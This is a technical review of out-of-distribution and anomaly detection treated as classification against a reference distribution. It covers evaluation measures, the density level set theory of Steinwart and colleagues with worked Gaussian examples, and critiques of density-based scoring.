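# Anomaly detection as classification, and its use for out-of-distribution detection in deep networks

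## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why use a classifier for it?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs to a trained model that do not come from the distribution that supplied its training data. It grew out of anomaly detection, an older field concerned with finding fraudulent payments, failing machines or diseased tissue among large amounts of ordinary data. In deep learning, the problem usually arises with classifiers. Suppose a neural network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs is given a photograph of an airplane. The network has one output for each class and the two always sum to one, so it classifies the airplane as a cat or a dog, and may well assign that answer a high probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for this to happen, the airplane only needs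 to contain some feature that separates cats from dogs.

The *normal data*, or in-distribution data, are the photographs that a detector should accept. "Normal" here does not refer to the Gaussian distribution. The *task classifier* is the network that sorts these photographs into cats and dogs. An *anomaly*, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, is an input that does not come from the distribution of the normal data, and the detector should flag it.

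A point can be rare without being an anomaly in this sense. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, instead define anomalies as points where the normal data have low probability density. By that definition, a cat of a rare breed, such as the LaPerm, could count. Li and colleagues distinguish rarity from anomaly because an odd-looking cat is no sign that the source of the data has changed. But Ruff and colleagues remark that the methods for finding either kind of point are essentially the same, so a detector may well flag the LaPerm anyway.

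Neighbouring fields have their own names for much of this. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) puts five of them into one scheme: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. OOD detection and open set recognition generally require the system to keep classifying cats and dogs correctly while rejecting airplanes, whereas anomaly and novelty detection require only the rejection. Outlier detection is slightly different because it searches a dataset that is already complete. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), starts from the same scheme.

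### New classes and changed conditions

The airplane is an example of *semantic shift*, in which the input belongs to a class for which the task classifier has no output. In *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same but the conditions change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with a system used at night, when the objects are familiar but its accuracy may drop.

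Most researchers in the field think a detector should not flag a dog photographed in the dark, because a good classifier ought to cope with such pictures and a detector that rejects them prevents it from doing so. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where an operator may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. The person who deploys the detector therefore has to decide what counts as normal, since the data alone do not determine it. This decision matters in practice. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurred dog as a dog in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods. They found that every current approach struggled once the normal test images included blurred, restyled or resampled ones.

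Anomalies also differ in how much they resemble the normal data. *Near OOD* inputs come from new but related classes, such as a fox shown to the cat and dog network. *Far OOD* inputs, such as a page of text or random noise, are clearly unlike the normal data. Benchmarks label whole datasets as near or far. For example, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, as normal data. They treat CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, because these also show single objects, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near datasets have only semantic shift, while far datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still uses the same two groups.

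The distinction between near and far is less clear for ImageNet, because its thousand classes cover so much that it is hard to say what counts as "related" to them. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well detectors did on them, so "near" here means little more than "hard to detect".

### The missing class

With a fair sample of anomalies, one could build a detector by labelling normal inputs 1 and anomalies 0 and fitting an ordinary two-class classifier. Normal data are plentiful, but anomalies are hard to sample fairly. As Ruff and colleagues observe, anything not normal is an anomaly by definition, so labelled anomalies rarely represent the whole class. For the cat and dog network, the class includes airplanes, X-rays, scanned invoices and animals that nobody has photographed yet. Similarly, a factory may have years of recordings from working machines but only a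 handful from broken ones, and the next breakdown may resemble none of them. A classifier fitted to those recordings learns to recognise the breakdowns in them, but its training doesn't determine how it will classify a new kind.

*One-class classification* responds by describing the normal data alone, with a boundary drawn around them. A detector can err in two ways: a false alarm rejects a normal input, and a miss accepts an anomaly. Avoiding false alarms on the training data is trivial, since a large enough ball encloses all of them. The hard part is to keep misses low with no anomalies to count. Support vector data description, a standard method of this kind, makes the ball as small as it reasonably can. Given training points x₁ to xₙ, it picks a centre c and a radius R that minimise

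R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²).

The term R² penalises the ball's size, the sum penalises points left outside, and ν, a number between 0 and 1, caps the fraction of training points that may fall outside. Practical versions put the ball in a space of features, because a ball in pixel space describes very few kinds of data. Ruff and colleagues derive the size penalty from the assumption that anomalies are spread evenly over the input space, so a smaller ball contains fewer of them. These anomalies act as a kind of second class, although the method never samples from it.

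An engineer who already has a task classifier can read its confidence instead. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns its raw outputs z₁ to z_K into probabilities exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*, as a measure of how normal an input is. The measure needs no retraining and no anomalies. It also seems to profit from better classifiers: *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes experiments in which accuracy on the known classes went closely together with success at spotting unknown ones. At face value the probability is misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its predictions carried an average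 probability of 91%. Real digits usually score higher still, though, and for detection only the order matters. (Li and colleagues object that doubt between cat and dog is a different thing from being neither.)

From here on, we focus on the response of training a classifier to tell the normal data from a stand-in for the anomalies. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object that there can be infinitely many OOD examples, so adding them all to the training set seems impossible. But the method only needs a boundary learned against a well-chosen stand-in to also separate the normal data from anomalies that weren't in the training set. A theorem shows that, with enough data, even uniform noise as the stand-in recovers the region where normal data are dense. Experiments are needed to find out whether the method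 also works for photographs and a finite training set.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of error

Each of these methods uses a *scoring function* to compute a number for every input, such as the negative of the distance from the centre of the ball, the maximum softmax probability, or the output of the two-class classifier. If high scores mean normal, the detector flags every input that scores below a *threshold*. The right threshold depends on the consequences of errors. Ruff and colleagues contrast a team of fraud analysts, who can investigate only so many alarms a day, with a card company that blocks cards automatically and angers a customer with every false alarm.

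Researchers who compare methods do not know these costs, so they report measures that do not depend on them. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random normal input as more normal than a random anomaly. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. *FPR95*, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass. A lower FPR95 is better.

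Ten invented scores show how the two behave.

| Input | Scores | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Anomaly | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

There are 25 ways to pair a normal input with an anomaly. The anomaly at 0.93 scores below three normal inputs, those at 0.80 and 0.70 score below four each, and those at 0.50 and 0.30 score below all five. That makes 21 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 84%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the normal inputs. With only five, it must accept them all, so it drops to 0.60. Three of the five anomalies then pass as well, giving an FPR95 of 60%. If the lowest normal score rose from 0.60 to 0.88, AUROC would rise to 92% and FPR95 would fall to 20%, so a few low-scoring normal inputs can make FPR95 much worse while having little effect on AUROC.

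The same gap appears in real results. Liang and colleagues report that the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7% when separating CIFAR-10 photographs from cropped Tiny ImageNet images. It ordered about 19 in 20 pairs correctly but failed to flag about a third of the anomalies.

Zhang and colleagues count anomalies as the positive class, so their version of the second measure is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. On the original ten scores, that is 40% instead of 60%. The AUROC is the same either way. Ruff and colleagues caution that the AUROC can overstate a detector's performance when anomalies are rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous and the detector flags 5% of the rest, it raises about fifty false alarms for each anomaly it catches.

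### Two designs for a test

In the *one-vs-rest* test, researchers take a dataset with labelled classes, treat one class as normal and treat the others as anomalies. With handwritten digits, they might train on images of 3 and test whether the detector rejects the other nine digits, then repeat this for each digit. All the images come from the same source, so the detector cannot succeed by detecting differences in camera or file format. However, as Ruff and colleagues note, such anomalies are all of one kind, and the test may never include something as simple as a noisy image.

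The *cross-dataset* test treats all the classes of one dataset as normal and takes the anomalies from other datasets. CIFAR-10 is commonly paired with house numbers. This test is closer to the situation of the cat and dog network, since there is a task classifier to protect, but the datasets must be checked for overlap. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because their content also occurs in CIFAR. Training anomalies can also overlap with test anomalies, which is the main flaw to watch for in tests of methods that train on stand-in anomalies. In the first version of OpenOOD the two sets of anomalies shared classes, which, as Zhang and colleagues admit, turned detection into ordinary supervised classification without anyone noticing.

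Results can depend heavily on how the test is designed. Liang and colleagues refined the softmax score with ODIN, which divides the raw outputs by a large constant and changes each image slightly to increase the network's confidence. In the comparison with cropped Tiny ImageNet, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. They chose its two settings on 1,000 held-out images from each anomaly dataset, but report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on anomalies from separate classes, dropped some older test sets whose resized images contain visible artefacts, and used a different network. On CIFAR-10, ODIN then scored an AUROC of 82.9% on near anomalies and 88.0% on far ones, below the plain softmax score's 88.0% and 90.7%. Because the two studies differ in several ways, we can't tell which difference removed ODIN's advantage.

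The labels "near" and "far" are also not always a reliable guide to how hard anomalies are to detect. With ImageNet as the normal data, the softmax score did worse on near anomalies (76.0%) than on far ones (85.2%), as expected. The order was reversed for CIFAR-100, with 80.3% on near anomalies and 77.8% on far ones.

### Where the second class comes from

The stand-in anomalies can be noise drawn uniformly from the space of possible inputs, or real data unrelated to the task, such as stock photographs. They can also be artificial examples produced by a generative model, or altered copies of the normal data, such as rotated images. If the model handles both images and text, a list of other class names can replace the outlier images.

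A deep network also learns a representation of the data, and researchers can adapt the method to it in three ways. They can have the detector share the features of a trained network, usually the vector computed just before the output layer. They can fit a model to the data or to those features and draw the outliers from that model. They can also place the comparison classes in the space of a pretrained model, where images and class names are both points and the distance between an image and a name reflects how well they match.

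## How does finding anomalies become a two-class problem?

Engineers were training classifiers to separate real data (labelled +1) from artificial anomalies (labelled −1) before they had a theorem to justify it. In 2001, Fan, Miller and colleagues applied this method to break-ins on computer networks in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*. They had first tried tuning a learning algorithm to produce narrower rules, and treating any connection that no rule covered as an anomaly. Neither worked well, because a learning algorithm trained only on normal connections has no second class to separate them from.

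A program made their artificial records by copying a real record and changing one feature to a different value. It made more of these copies around rare values, so that the learned rules would not merge a small, isolated group of normal records with a larger group and accept everything in between as normal.

On simulated traffic from a military network, rules learned from normal connections and an equal number of artificial near misses flagged 94.26% of the intrusions. Only 2.02% of the alarms were normal connections. (The usual false-alarm rate is instead the share of normal connections that set off an alarm.) The rules flagged 94.31% of denial-of-service attacks, which swamp a machine with traffic, but only 1.34% of probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weak points. The overall rate is high because most of the intrusions were denial-of-service attacks. Since the method came with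 no account of what the classifier was estimating, it is hard to say whether the rules or the artificial records caused the missed probes.

Two years later, in *Resampling Approach for Anomaly Detection in Multispectral Images*, Theiler and Cai used a simpler second class to find odd pixels in satellite images. It consisted of points scattered evenly over the range of possible pixel values. They credit the approach to a statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, who call it "unsupervised as supervised learning". Some of the scattered points fall among the normal data, so some ordinary values are labelled as anomalies. Fan and colleagues had suggested filtering out artificial records that a first model classified as normal. Theiler and Cai kept the overlap because with it the method looks for the smallest region that holds a given share of the normal data.

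The artificial points need to overlap the normal data, even where it is crowded, because they are the reference for judging how crowded it is. Suppose we draw 1,000 normal points from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and 1,000 artificial points uniformly from the interval between −5 and 5. Between 0 and 0.5 there will be about 191 normal points and 50 artificial ones, so a classifier that goes with the majority accepts this stretch. Between 2.5 and 3 there will be about 5 normal points and 50 artificial ones, so it flags that stretch.

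### From labels to a density level set

A talk by Theiler on this work inspired Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, to work out exactly what such a classifier learns. They assume that anomalies are not concentrated, and define "concentrated" by comparing two distributions. Q is the unknown distribution of the normal data, and μ is a *reference distribution* that the user chooses and can sample from. The *density ratio* h(x) is the density of Q at x divided by the density of μ at x. If h(x) = 3, normal data are three times as dense around x as reference samples.

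The user also chooses a threshold ρ greater than 0. An input x is an anomaly if h(x) ≤ ρ, and the remaining inputs form the *density level set* {h > ρ}. Inputs are anomalous only relative to this definition, so changing μ or ρ changes which ones count as anomalies.

To turn this into classification, imagine generating labelled examples with a biased coin. With probability s, draw a point from Q and label it +1. With probability 1 − s, draw a point from μ and label it −1. Around any x, the two kinds of point occur in the proportion s·h(x) to 1 − s, so the probability that a point at x carries the normal label is

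P(+1 | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

The best possible classifier labels x "normal" when this probability exceeds 1/2. That happens when s·h(x) > 1 − s, or equivalently when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If s = 1/(1 + ρ), the right-hand side equals ρ, so the region labelled normal is the level set {h > ρ}, except possibly on a set of μ-probability zero.

The threshold ρ therefore fixes the proportions of the mixture. With ρ = 1 the two classes have equal weight, and with ρ = 0.1 the normal data weigh ten times as much as the reference data. One can draw any number of reference samples and weight the errors to match these proportions. Adding as many artificial points as there are real ones without weighting them, as Fan and colleagues did, implicitly sets ρ = 1.

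With this choice of s, the formula simplifies to h(x)/(h(x) + ρ), which increases with h(x). A classifier that estimates this probability accurately therefore ranks all inputs by density ratio, so one classifier is enough for every threshold. For example, if we train it with ρ = 1 and accept inputs whose probability exceeds 1/11 instead of 1/2, we get the level set for ρ = 0.1.

### A Gaussian against a uniform reference

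In the example above, Q is the standard Gaussian and μ is uniform on [−5, 5], with density 1/10. The density ratio is therefore ten times the Gaussian density, which peaks at about 3.99 at x = 0 and falls off on both sides. For ρ = 1, the level set is where the Gaussian density exceeds 0.1, or |x| < 1.66. The table shows how the level set changes with ρ.

| ρ | Accepted region | Normal data flagged | Share of the interval accepted | Error of the best classifier | Error of the best constant answer |
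|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | \|x\| < 1.18 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 33% |
| 1 | \|x\| < 1.66 | 9.6% | 33% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.1 | \|x\| < 2.72 | 0.7% | 54% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | \|x\| < 3.46 | 0.05% | 69% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The point x = 2 has a density ratio of 0.54, so with the same data and reference it is an anomaly for ρ = 1 and normal for ρ = 0.1. Values of ρ well above 1 are of little use because the detector flags a quarter of the normal data at ρ = 2 and everything at ρ = 4 or higher.

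With ρ = 1, even a perfect detector gets 21% of the labels wrong (fifth column), because a third of the artificial points land in the accepted region and a tenth of the normal ones fall outside it. The error alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector's quality. It has to be compared with the last column, which shows the error achievable by giving every input the same answer.

The reference distribution has no points at x = 7, and fewer than one normal sample in a million falls outside the interval, so a trained classifier has almost no data there. The formula also wrongly classifies x = 7 as normal, because normal samples can occur there, however rarely, and artificial points cannot. A reference distribution therefore has to cover every region where anomalies might appear.

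### Measuring error without any anomalies

An engineer who has built two detectors from normal data alone would like to know which is better. The obvious measure, and the standard one in the statistical literature before 2005, compares the region a detector accepts with the true level set and adds up the disagreement:

S(f) = μ(inputs in exactly one of the two regions).

Nobody can compute this, because the true level set is unknown. Steinwart and colleagues knew of no method that estimates it from test data with guaranteed accuracy. They strongly believed that none can exist, but offered no proof.

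The error of the classifier, or its *risk*, is easier to get at. It combines two quantities. The *alarm rate* is the share of normal data that the detector flags, and the *volume* is the share of reference samples that it accepts:

R(f) = (1/(1 + ρ)) · alarm rate + (ρ/(1 + ρ)) · volume.

We can estimate the alarm rate from held-out normal data and the volume from fresh samples from μ, without any real anomalies. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value, lets us calculate how accurate these estimates are. With 100,000 test points, an estimated rate is within half a percentage point of the truth with a probability above 98%. An engineer can also choose a detector's settings by comparing the risk of each one on validation data.

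The risk is a sound substitute only if a low risk means that the accepted region is close to the level set. Steinwart and colleagues prove that it does in the limit. Take a sequence of classifiers, and let R* be the lowest risk that any classifier could achieve. Then S falls to zero if and only if R falls to R*. The proof rests on an expression for the excess risk. If E is the region where a detector disagrees with the true level set, then

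R(f) − R* = (1/(1 + ρ)) ∫_E |h − ρ| dμ.

Each misplaced point adds to the risk in proportion to how far its density ratio lies from the threshold. When E shrinks to nothing, so does the integral. In the other direction, |h − ρ| is positive almost everywhere, so the integral can only vanish if E does. (This uses an assumption that the density ratio does not sit exactly at ρ over any region that μ can reach.)

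The two measures can, however, rank a particular pair of detectors differently. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 1, suppose one detector accepts |x| < 2, which is too wide. It misplaces 6.7% of the interval but adds only 0.8 percentage points to the risk, because the points it wrongly accepts are borderline. A second detector has the correct outer boundary but wrongly rejects the narrow strip |x| < 0.05. It misplaces 1% of the interval but adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk, so it is better by set difference and worse by risk. Risk seems the more useful guide here, since the rejected strip contains 4% of all normal data.

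How closely the two measures agree depends on how steeply the density ratio crosses the threshold. Steinwart and colleagues give an inequality in each direction. If h is bounded, the excess risk is at most a constant times S. For the converse they need a number q, the *density exponent*, which limits how much of the reference distribution lies near the threshold. For some constant C and all small t,

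μ(|h − ρ| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^q.

They then show that S(f) ≤ c·(R(f) − R*)^(q/(1+q)) for some constant c. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 1, the share of the interval where h lies within t of 1 is about 0.24t, so q = 1 and the bound is proportional to the square root of the excess risk, R(f) − R*. Cutting the excess risk to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the misplaced volume, S(f). If the density ratio h drops abruptly at the threshold, q is large and the bound shrinks almost in proportion to the excess risk. If h is nearly flat around the threshold, q is small, and a detector can misplace a lot of volume even when its risk is close to the minimum.

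Statisticians had used the same risk in another form since the 1980s. To find clusters and peaks in data, they maximised the *excess mass*, the share of normal data in a region minus ρ times the region's volume. Steinwart and colleagues show that the excess mass of the region a detector accepts equals 1 − (1 + ρ)·R(f). For the best detector in the Gaussian example with ρ = 1, the excess mass is 0.904 − 0.333 = 0.571, which matches 1 − 2 × 0.2145. Maximising excess mass on training data therefore amounts to minimising a classifier's training error. According to Steinwart and colleagues, nobody had noticed this, and earlier work had used excess mass only to find regions, not to evaluate them.

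### A support vector machine for density levels

None of this yet provides an algorithm, because one cannot search through all possible classifiers for the one with the lowest risk. Steinwart and colleagues adapted the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that balances errors on the training data against the complexity of its decision function. Given normal data x₁ to xₙ, it finds the function f that minimises

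λ‖f‖² + (1/((1 + ρ)n)) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + (ρ/(1 + ρ)) E_μ[max(0, 1 + f(x))],

and flags every input for which f(x) ≤ 0. The first term penalises complicated functions, and λ sets how strongly. The second penalises normal points that f flags or only just accepts, and the third does the same for reference points that f accepts or only just flags. The last two terms carry the same weights as the alarm rate and the volume in the risk. In the experiments the function also has a constant offset.

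The average over μ rarely has a convenient formula, so the algorithm replaces it with an average over random samples from μ. The result is an ordinary two-class SVM with unequal class weights, which existing software can train. Because of the penalty max(0, 1 − f), the SVM estimates only whether the probability is above or below 1/2, so a new threshold requires a new training run.

With enough data, the SVM finds the right answer whatever the normal data look like. This holds for a bounded input space and a suitable kernel (the function that measures similarity between inputs), such as the common Gaussian one. As the number of normal points n grows, with equally many reference samples, and λ shrinks towards zero slowly enough, the probability that the risk is within any fixed distance of R* tends to 1. By the equivalence above, the misplaced volume S also tends to zero. The theorem as printed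 in 2005 has this probability tending to 0 instead of 1, which must be a misprint. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel's *Density Level Detection is Classification*, the conference paper of the year before, correctly states that the probability of *exceeding* R* by a fixed amount tends to 0.

This guarantee does not specify how much data is enough. The conference paper also bounds the speed of learning, depending on how the density ratio behaves near the threshold and on the number of dimensions d. If the reference is uniform and the density ratio crosses the threshold at a steady slope, as in the Gaussian example, the bound on the excess risk is roughly n^(−2/(d+4)) for two or more dimensions. In ten dimensions the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound takes 128 times as much data. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the bound hardly improves however many photographs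 one collects. Real data may be much easier to learn from than the worst case the bound covers, but for photographs the theory guarantees little about finite training sets.

Steinwart and colleagues expected similar results for many other classification algorithms, though a neural network needs its own proof. Their result justifies the older practice of using artificial data only when the samples come from the chosen reference distribution μ and the errors are weighted correctly. They warned that generating the samples in other ways may lead to bad performance. Filtering, as Fan and colleagues proposed, changes the reference distribution in a way that depends on the first model's mistakes.

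### How the method did in experiments

Steinwart and colleagues compared their SVM with three methods that model only the normal data. One was the one-class SVM, which is closely related to the enclosing ball used in support vector data description. The other two fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians, respectively, and flagged points of low density. They also tried a method that places a small bump of density on every training point, but left out its results because it did substantially worse in every case. They chose each method's settings by its risk on validation data.

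The first two tests used synthetic data in ten dimensions. In the first, each coordinate was an average of two to five uniform random numbers, some of them shared between coordinates, which gives a roughly Gaussian cloud. The second shifted a random half of such points one unit along the last axis, which gives two clouds. The reference points were drawn uniformly from a box around the data. Each method was trained on 1,000 normal points and 2,000 reference points and tested on 100,000 of each.

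The single Gaussian and the Gaussian mixture did best on the first set, and the mixture did best on the second, as one would expect on data this close to Gaussian. For most values of ρ, the new SVM came next. The one-class SVM was clearly worse at small values of ρ, the useful range. The gap was larger for the two clouds, and it grew further with less training data.

For the third test, Steinwart and colleagues recorded the outgoing traffic of a working computer for 16 months. They summarised each hour by 12 features, such as the number of sessions and the number of different addresses contacted, which gave 11,664 records. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and used a uniform reference over the 12-dimensional cube. On this less tidy data, the new SVM and the Gaussian mixture had almost identical risks, and both did much better than the single Gaussian and the one-class SVM at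 every ρ except 0.05, where the tuning procedure happened to pick a mixture with only one component.

Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the one-class SVM is not entirely fair, because its score depends on a reference distribution that it does not use in training. They tried to compensate by tuning it on the same validation risk, and knew of no fairer approach. Theiler and Cai point out that the one-class SVM also minimises volume in the feature space defined by its kernel, not in the space of the data. So its poor results partly reflect a different goal. The mixture of Gaussians is a better comparison because it works with density relative to a uniform distribution, and the new SVM did not clearly beat it in any of the three tests.

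The traffic experiment also had very few artificial points where they could do much to determine the boundary. The accepted regions filled at most about a hundredth of the cube, and often far less. A region that fills one ten-thousandth of the cube contains, on average, one of the 10,000 artificial points used for training. Most of the others lay in empty parts of the cube.

The experiment also included no known attacks. The researchers treated all 11,664 hours as normal, so a low risk means that the detector separates real traffic from uniform noise, not that it would catch an intruder. Steinwart and colleagues argue that it is proper to treat these as separate questions. Suppose that 1% of the traffic consists of unlabelled attacks. If μ were the distribution of attacks and ρ were 0.02, running the method on this traffic would give the best possible attack detector, because exactly half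 of the traffic is hostile where the density ratio is 0.02. But nobody knows the distribution of attacks, so the user has to guess μ and ρ, and a bad guess can ruin a detector even if it finds its level set perfectly.

For this reason they call it problematic to grade anomaly detectors on datasets with hidden class labels, a practice already common in 2005. The one-vs-rest and cross-dataset tests both work this way. A poor AUROC on such a test can mean that the detector estimated its level set badly, or that it estimated the set well but the test anomalies lie inside it. More training data helps in the first case, but the second requires a different reference distribution or threshold.

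## What does the reference distribution assume about anomalies?

The choice of reference distribution can reverse a detector's verdict on an input. Take the standard Gaussian as the normal data again, and fix the threshold ρ at 1. Against the uniform reference on [−5, 5], the point −4 has a density ratio of 0.0013, so it is an anomaly. Now swap the uniform reference for a Gaussian centred at 2, also with standard deviation 1. The density ratio becomes

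h(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 2)²/2) = exp(2 − 2x),

which is greater than 1 for every x below 1. The point −4 now counts as normal, with a ratio of about 22,000, although only about 3 normal points in 100,000 fall below it.

| x | Ratio to the uniform reference | Verdict | Ratio to the Gaussian at 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0013 | anomaly | 22,026 | normal |
| 0 | 3.99 | normal | 7.39 | normal |
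| 1.5 | 1.30 | normal | 0.37 | anomaly |
| 4 | 0.0013 | anomaly | 0.0025 | anomaly |

Both columns of verdicts are correct for their own reference. If anomalies come from the Gaussian at 2, they almost never reach −4, so a point there is much more likely to be normal. If a broken sensor can also produce −4, the second reference was a bad choice. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because flagging −4 would take a ρ above 22,000, and the detector would then flag practically all the normal data too.

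### Anomalies that are not concentrated

Engineers seldom have such a specific idea of their anomalies. The usual assumption, which Steinwart and colleagues start from, is that anomalies are not concentrated. Many popular methods rely on it without an explicit reference distribution. Gaussian mixtures, nearest-neighbour density estimates and kernel density estimates all measure density against a uniform μ, so the user chooses only ρ. Steinwart and colleagues think a uniform reference may be reasonable when nothing else is known. Their method also works when μ has no known formula, as long as one can draw samples from it.

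The assumption fails when many anomalies are nearly identical. A denial-of-service attack, for example, can produce thousands of nearly identical connections. If they fall in a region where normal traffic is twice as dense as the uniform reference, the density ratio is 2, and a detector with ρ = 1 accepts the attack. If the attack is fifty times as dense as the uniform reference there, using the attack's own distribution as the reference would lower the ratio to 0.04, and the detector would reject it.

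### Uniform in which coordinates?

"Spread evenly" also depends on how the data are recorded. An engineer monitoring a machine's vibration can record its frequency, between 10 and 100 hertz, or its period, between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. Noise drawn uniformly over the frequencies has half its samples above 55 hertz, while noise drawn uniformly over the periods has half below about 18 hertz. Detectors trained against these two kinds of noise therefore have different level sets, even though both recordings contain the same information.

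Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make this the basis of a general objection to scoring inputs by density. If an invertible function f turns x into a new coordinate, the density changes to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′. Stretching a region therefore lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density. Going from centimetres to metres multiplies every density by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Uneven stretching can change the ranking completely. For example, if we replace each x in the Gaussian example with the share of normal data below it, the new values are uniform between 0 and 1. The points that were at 0 and 4 then both have density 1, so density no longer separates them.

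The conversion doesn't change the density ratio, because it transforms the reference as well as the data. In the new coordinates, the old uniform reference has density 0.1/φ(x), where φ is the Gaussian density. The ratio is still 10φ(x), which is 3.99 at x = 0 and 0.0013 at x = 4.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a change of coordinates can make the density equal to almost any positive score, and that it needs to alter only one coordinate. Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't prevent such changes, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can leave a standard Gaussian unchanged and still swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly. They concede that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector. But camera makers and people who resize images also choose coordinates, for other purposes.

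Their example is an image of 15,625 pixels. Almost all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The printed share of white pixels is far smaller, but that must be a misprint, since the densities they report require about one in a thousand.) The blacks spread over a volume of colours a thousand times as large as the whites do, so black and white pixels have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the grey pixels, whereas a person would pick out the white ones. The model's choice is defensible, since the grey pixels are the rarest, but the example shows that density and visual intuition can disagree even without estimation error.

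Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with categories. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and a model learns how frequent each breed is. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, the model assigns any particular dog a probability 100 times lower than it assigns any particular cat. That difference doesn't help detect airplanes, and a coarser model that only distinguishes cats from dogs would work better.

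A density ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that it requires the user to guess explicitly how anomalies are distributed. That requirement seems reasonable, since scoring by density relies on the same kind of guess without stating it.

### A verdict needs reference samples nearby

The uniform reference on [−5, 5] failed at x = 7, where it has no samples. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends ruling out such gaps with a reference distribution that is positive over the whole input space. Where neither the normal data nor the reference has any density, the probability that an input is normal is undefined. Steinwart and colleagues extend part of their theory to normal data that fall outside the reference. In that case, low risk still implies a nearly correct region, but the converse apparently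 no longer holds.

Requiring the reference density to be positive everywhere is a weak condition. The Gaussian centred at 2 meets it, yet only about one in a billion of its samples falls below −4. If 1% of the reference samples instead come from the uniform distribution on [−5, 5] and the rest from the Gaussian, the level set for ρ = 1 runs from −3.46 to 1.00. The detector now flags −4 and still treats the region around 2 as the main source of anomalies. However, in a training set with 2,000 reference samples, about 20 would come from the uniform distribution and only about three of those would lie below −3.46, so a trained classifier would have almost no evidence for where to place the left boundary.

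### A density model is a discriminator against noise

If the reference distribution is uniform, dividing by its density only changes the scale. Bitterwolf and colleagues use this to relate two families of detectors that look different. They call two scoring functions equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores rank all inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95 on every test.

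An ideal discriminator ranks inputs by the ratio of their densities under the two classes, whatever the proportions of the classes. If the second class is uniform noise, this is the same as ranking inputs by the exact density of the normal data. A *likelihood ratio* divides an input's density under one model by its density under another. If both models are exact, it gives the same ranking as an ideal discriminator between the distributions they were trained on.

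So someone who fits a density model and flags inputs of low density has chosen uniform noise as the reference, knowingly or not. Li and colleagues show what that choice can cost with normal data from the standard Gaussian and anomalies from the Gaussian centred at 2. The exact density model scores an input x as more normal the closer it is to 0. It misorders a pair when the normal point X lies farther from 0 than the anomaly Y. To calculate how often that happens, note that |Y| > |X| exactly when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These are independent Gaussians with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.921, and the AUROC is

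0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855.

The best possible score is the density ratio between the two Gaussians, exp(2 − 2x), which is higher for smaller values of x and has an AUROC of 92.1%. Li and colleagues observe that a Gaussian model reaches this AUROC when its centre moves towards minus infinity, because its density is then also higher for smaller values. In practice a centre at −5 is enough, and that model detects anomalies better than the true density does, even though it describes the normal data very badly.

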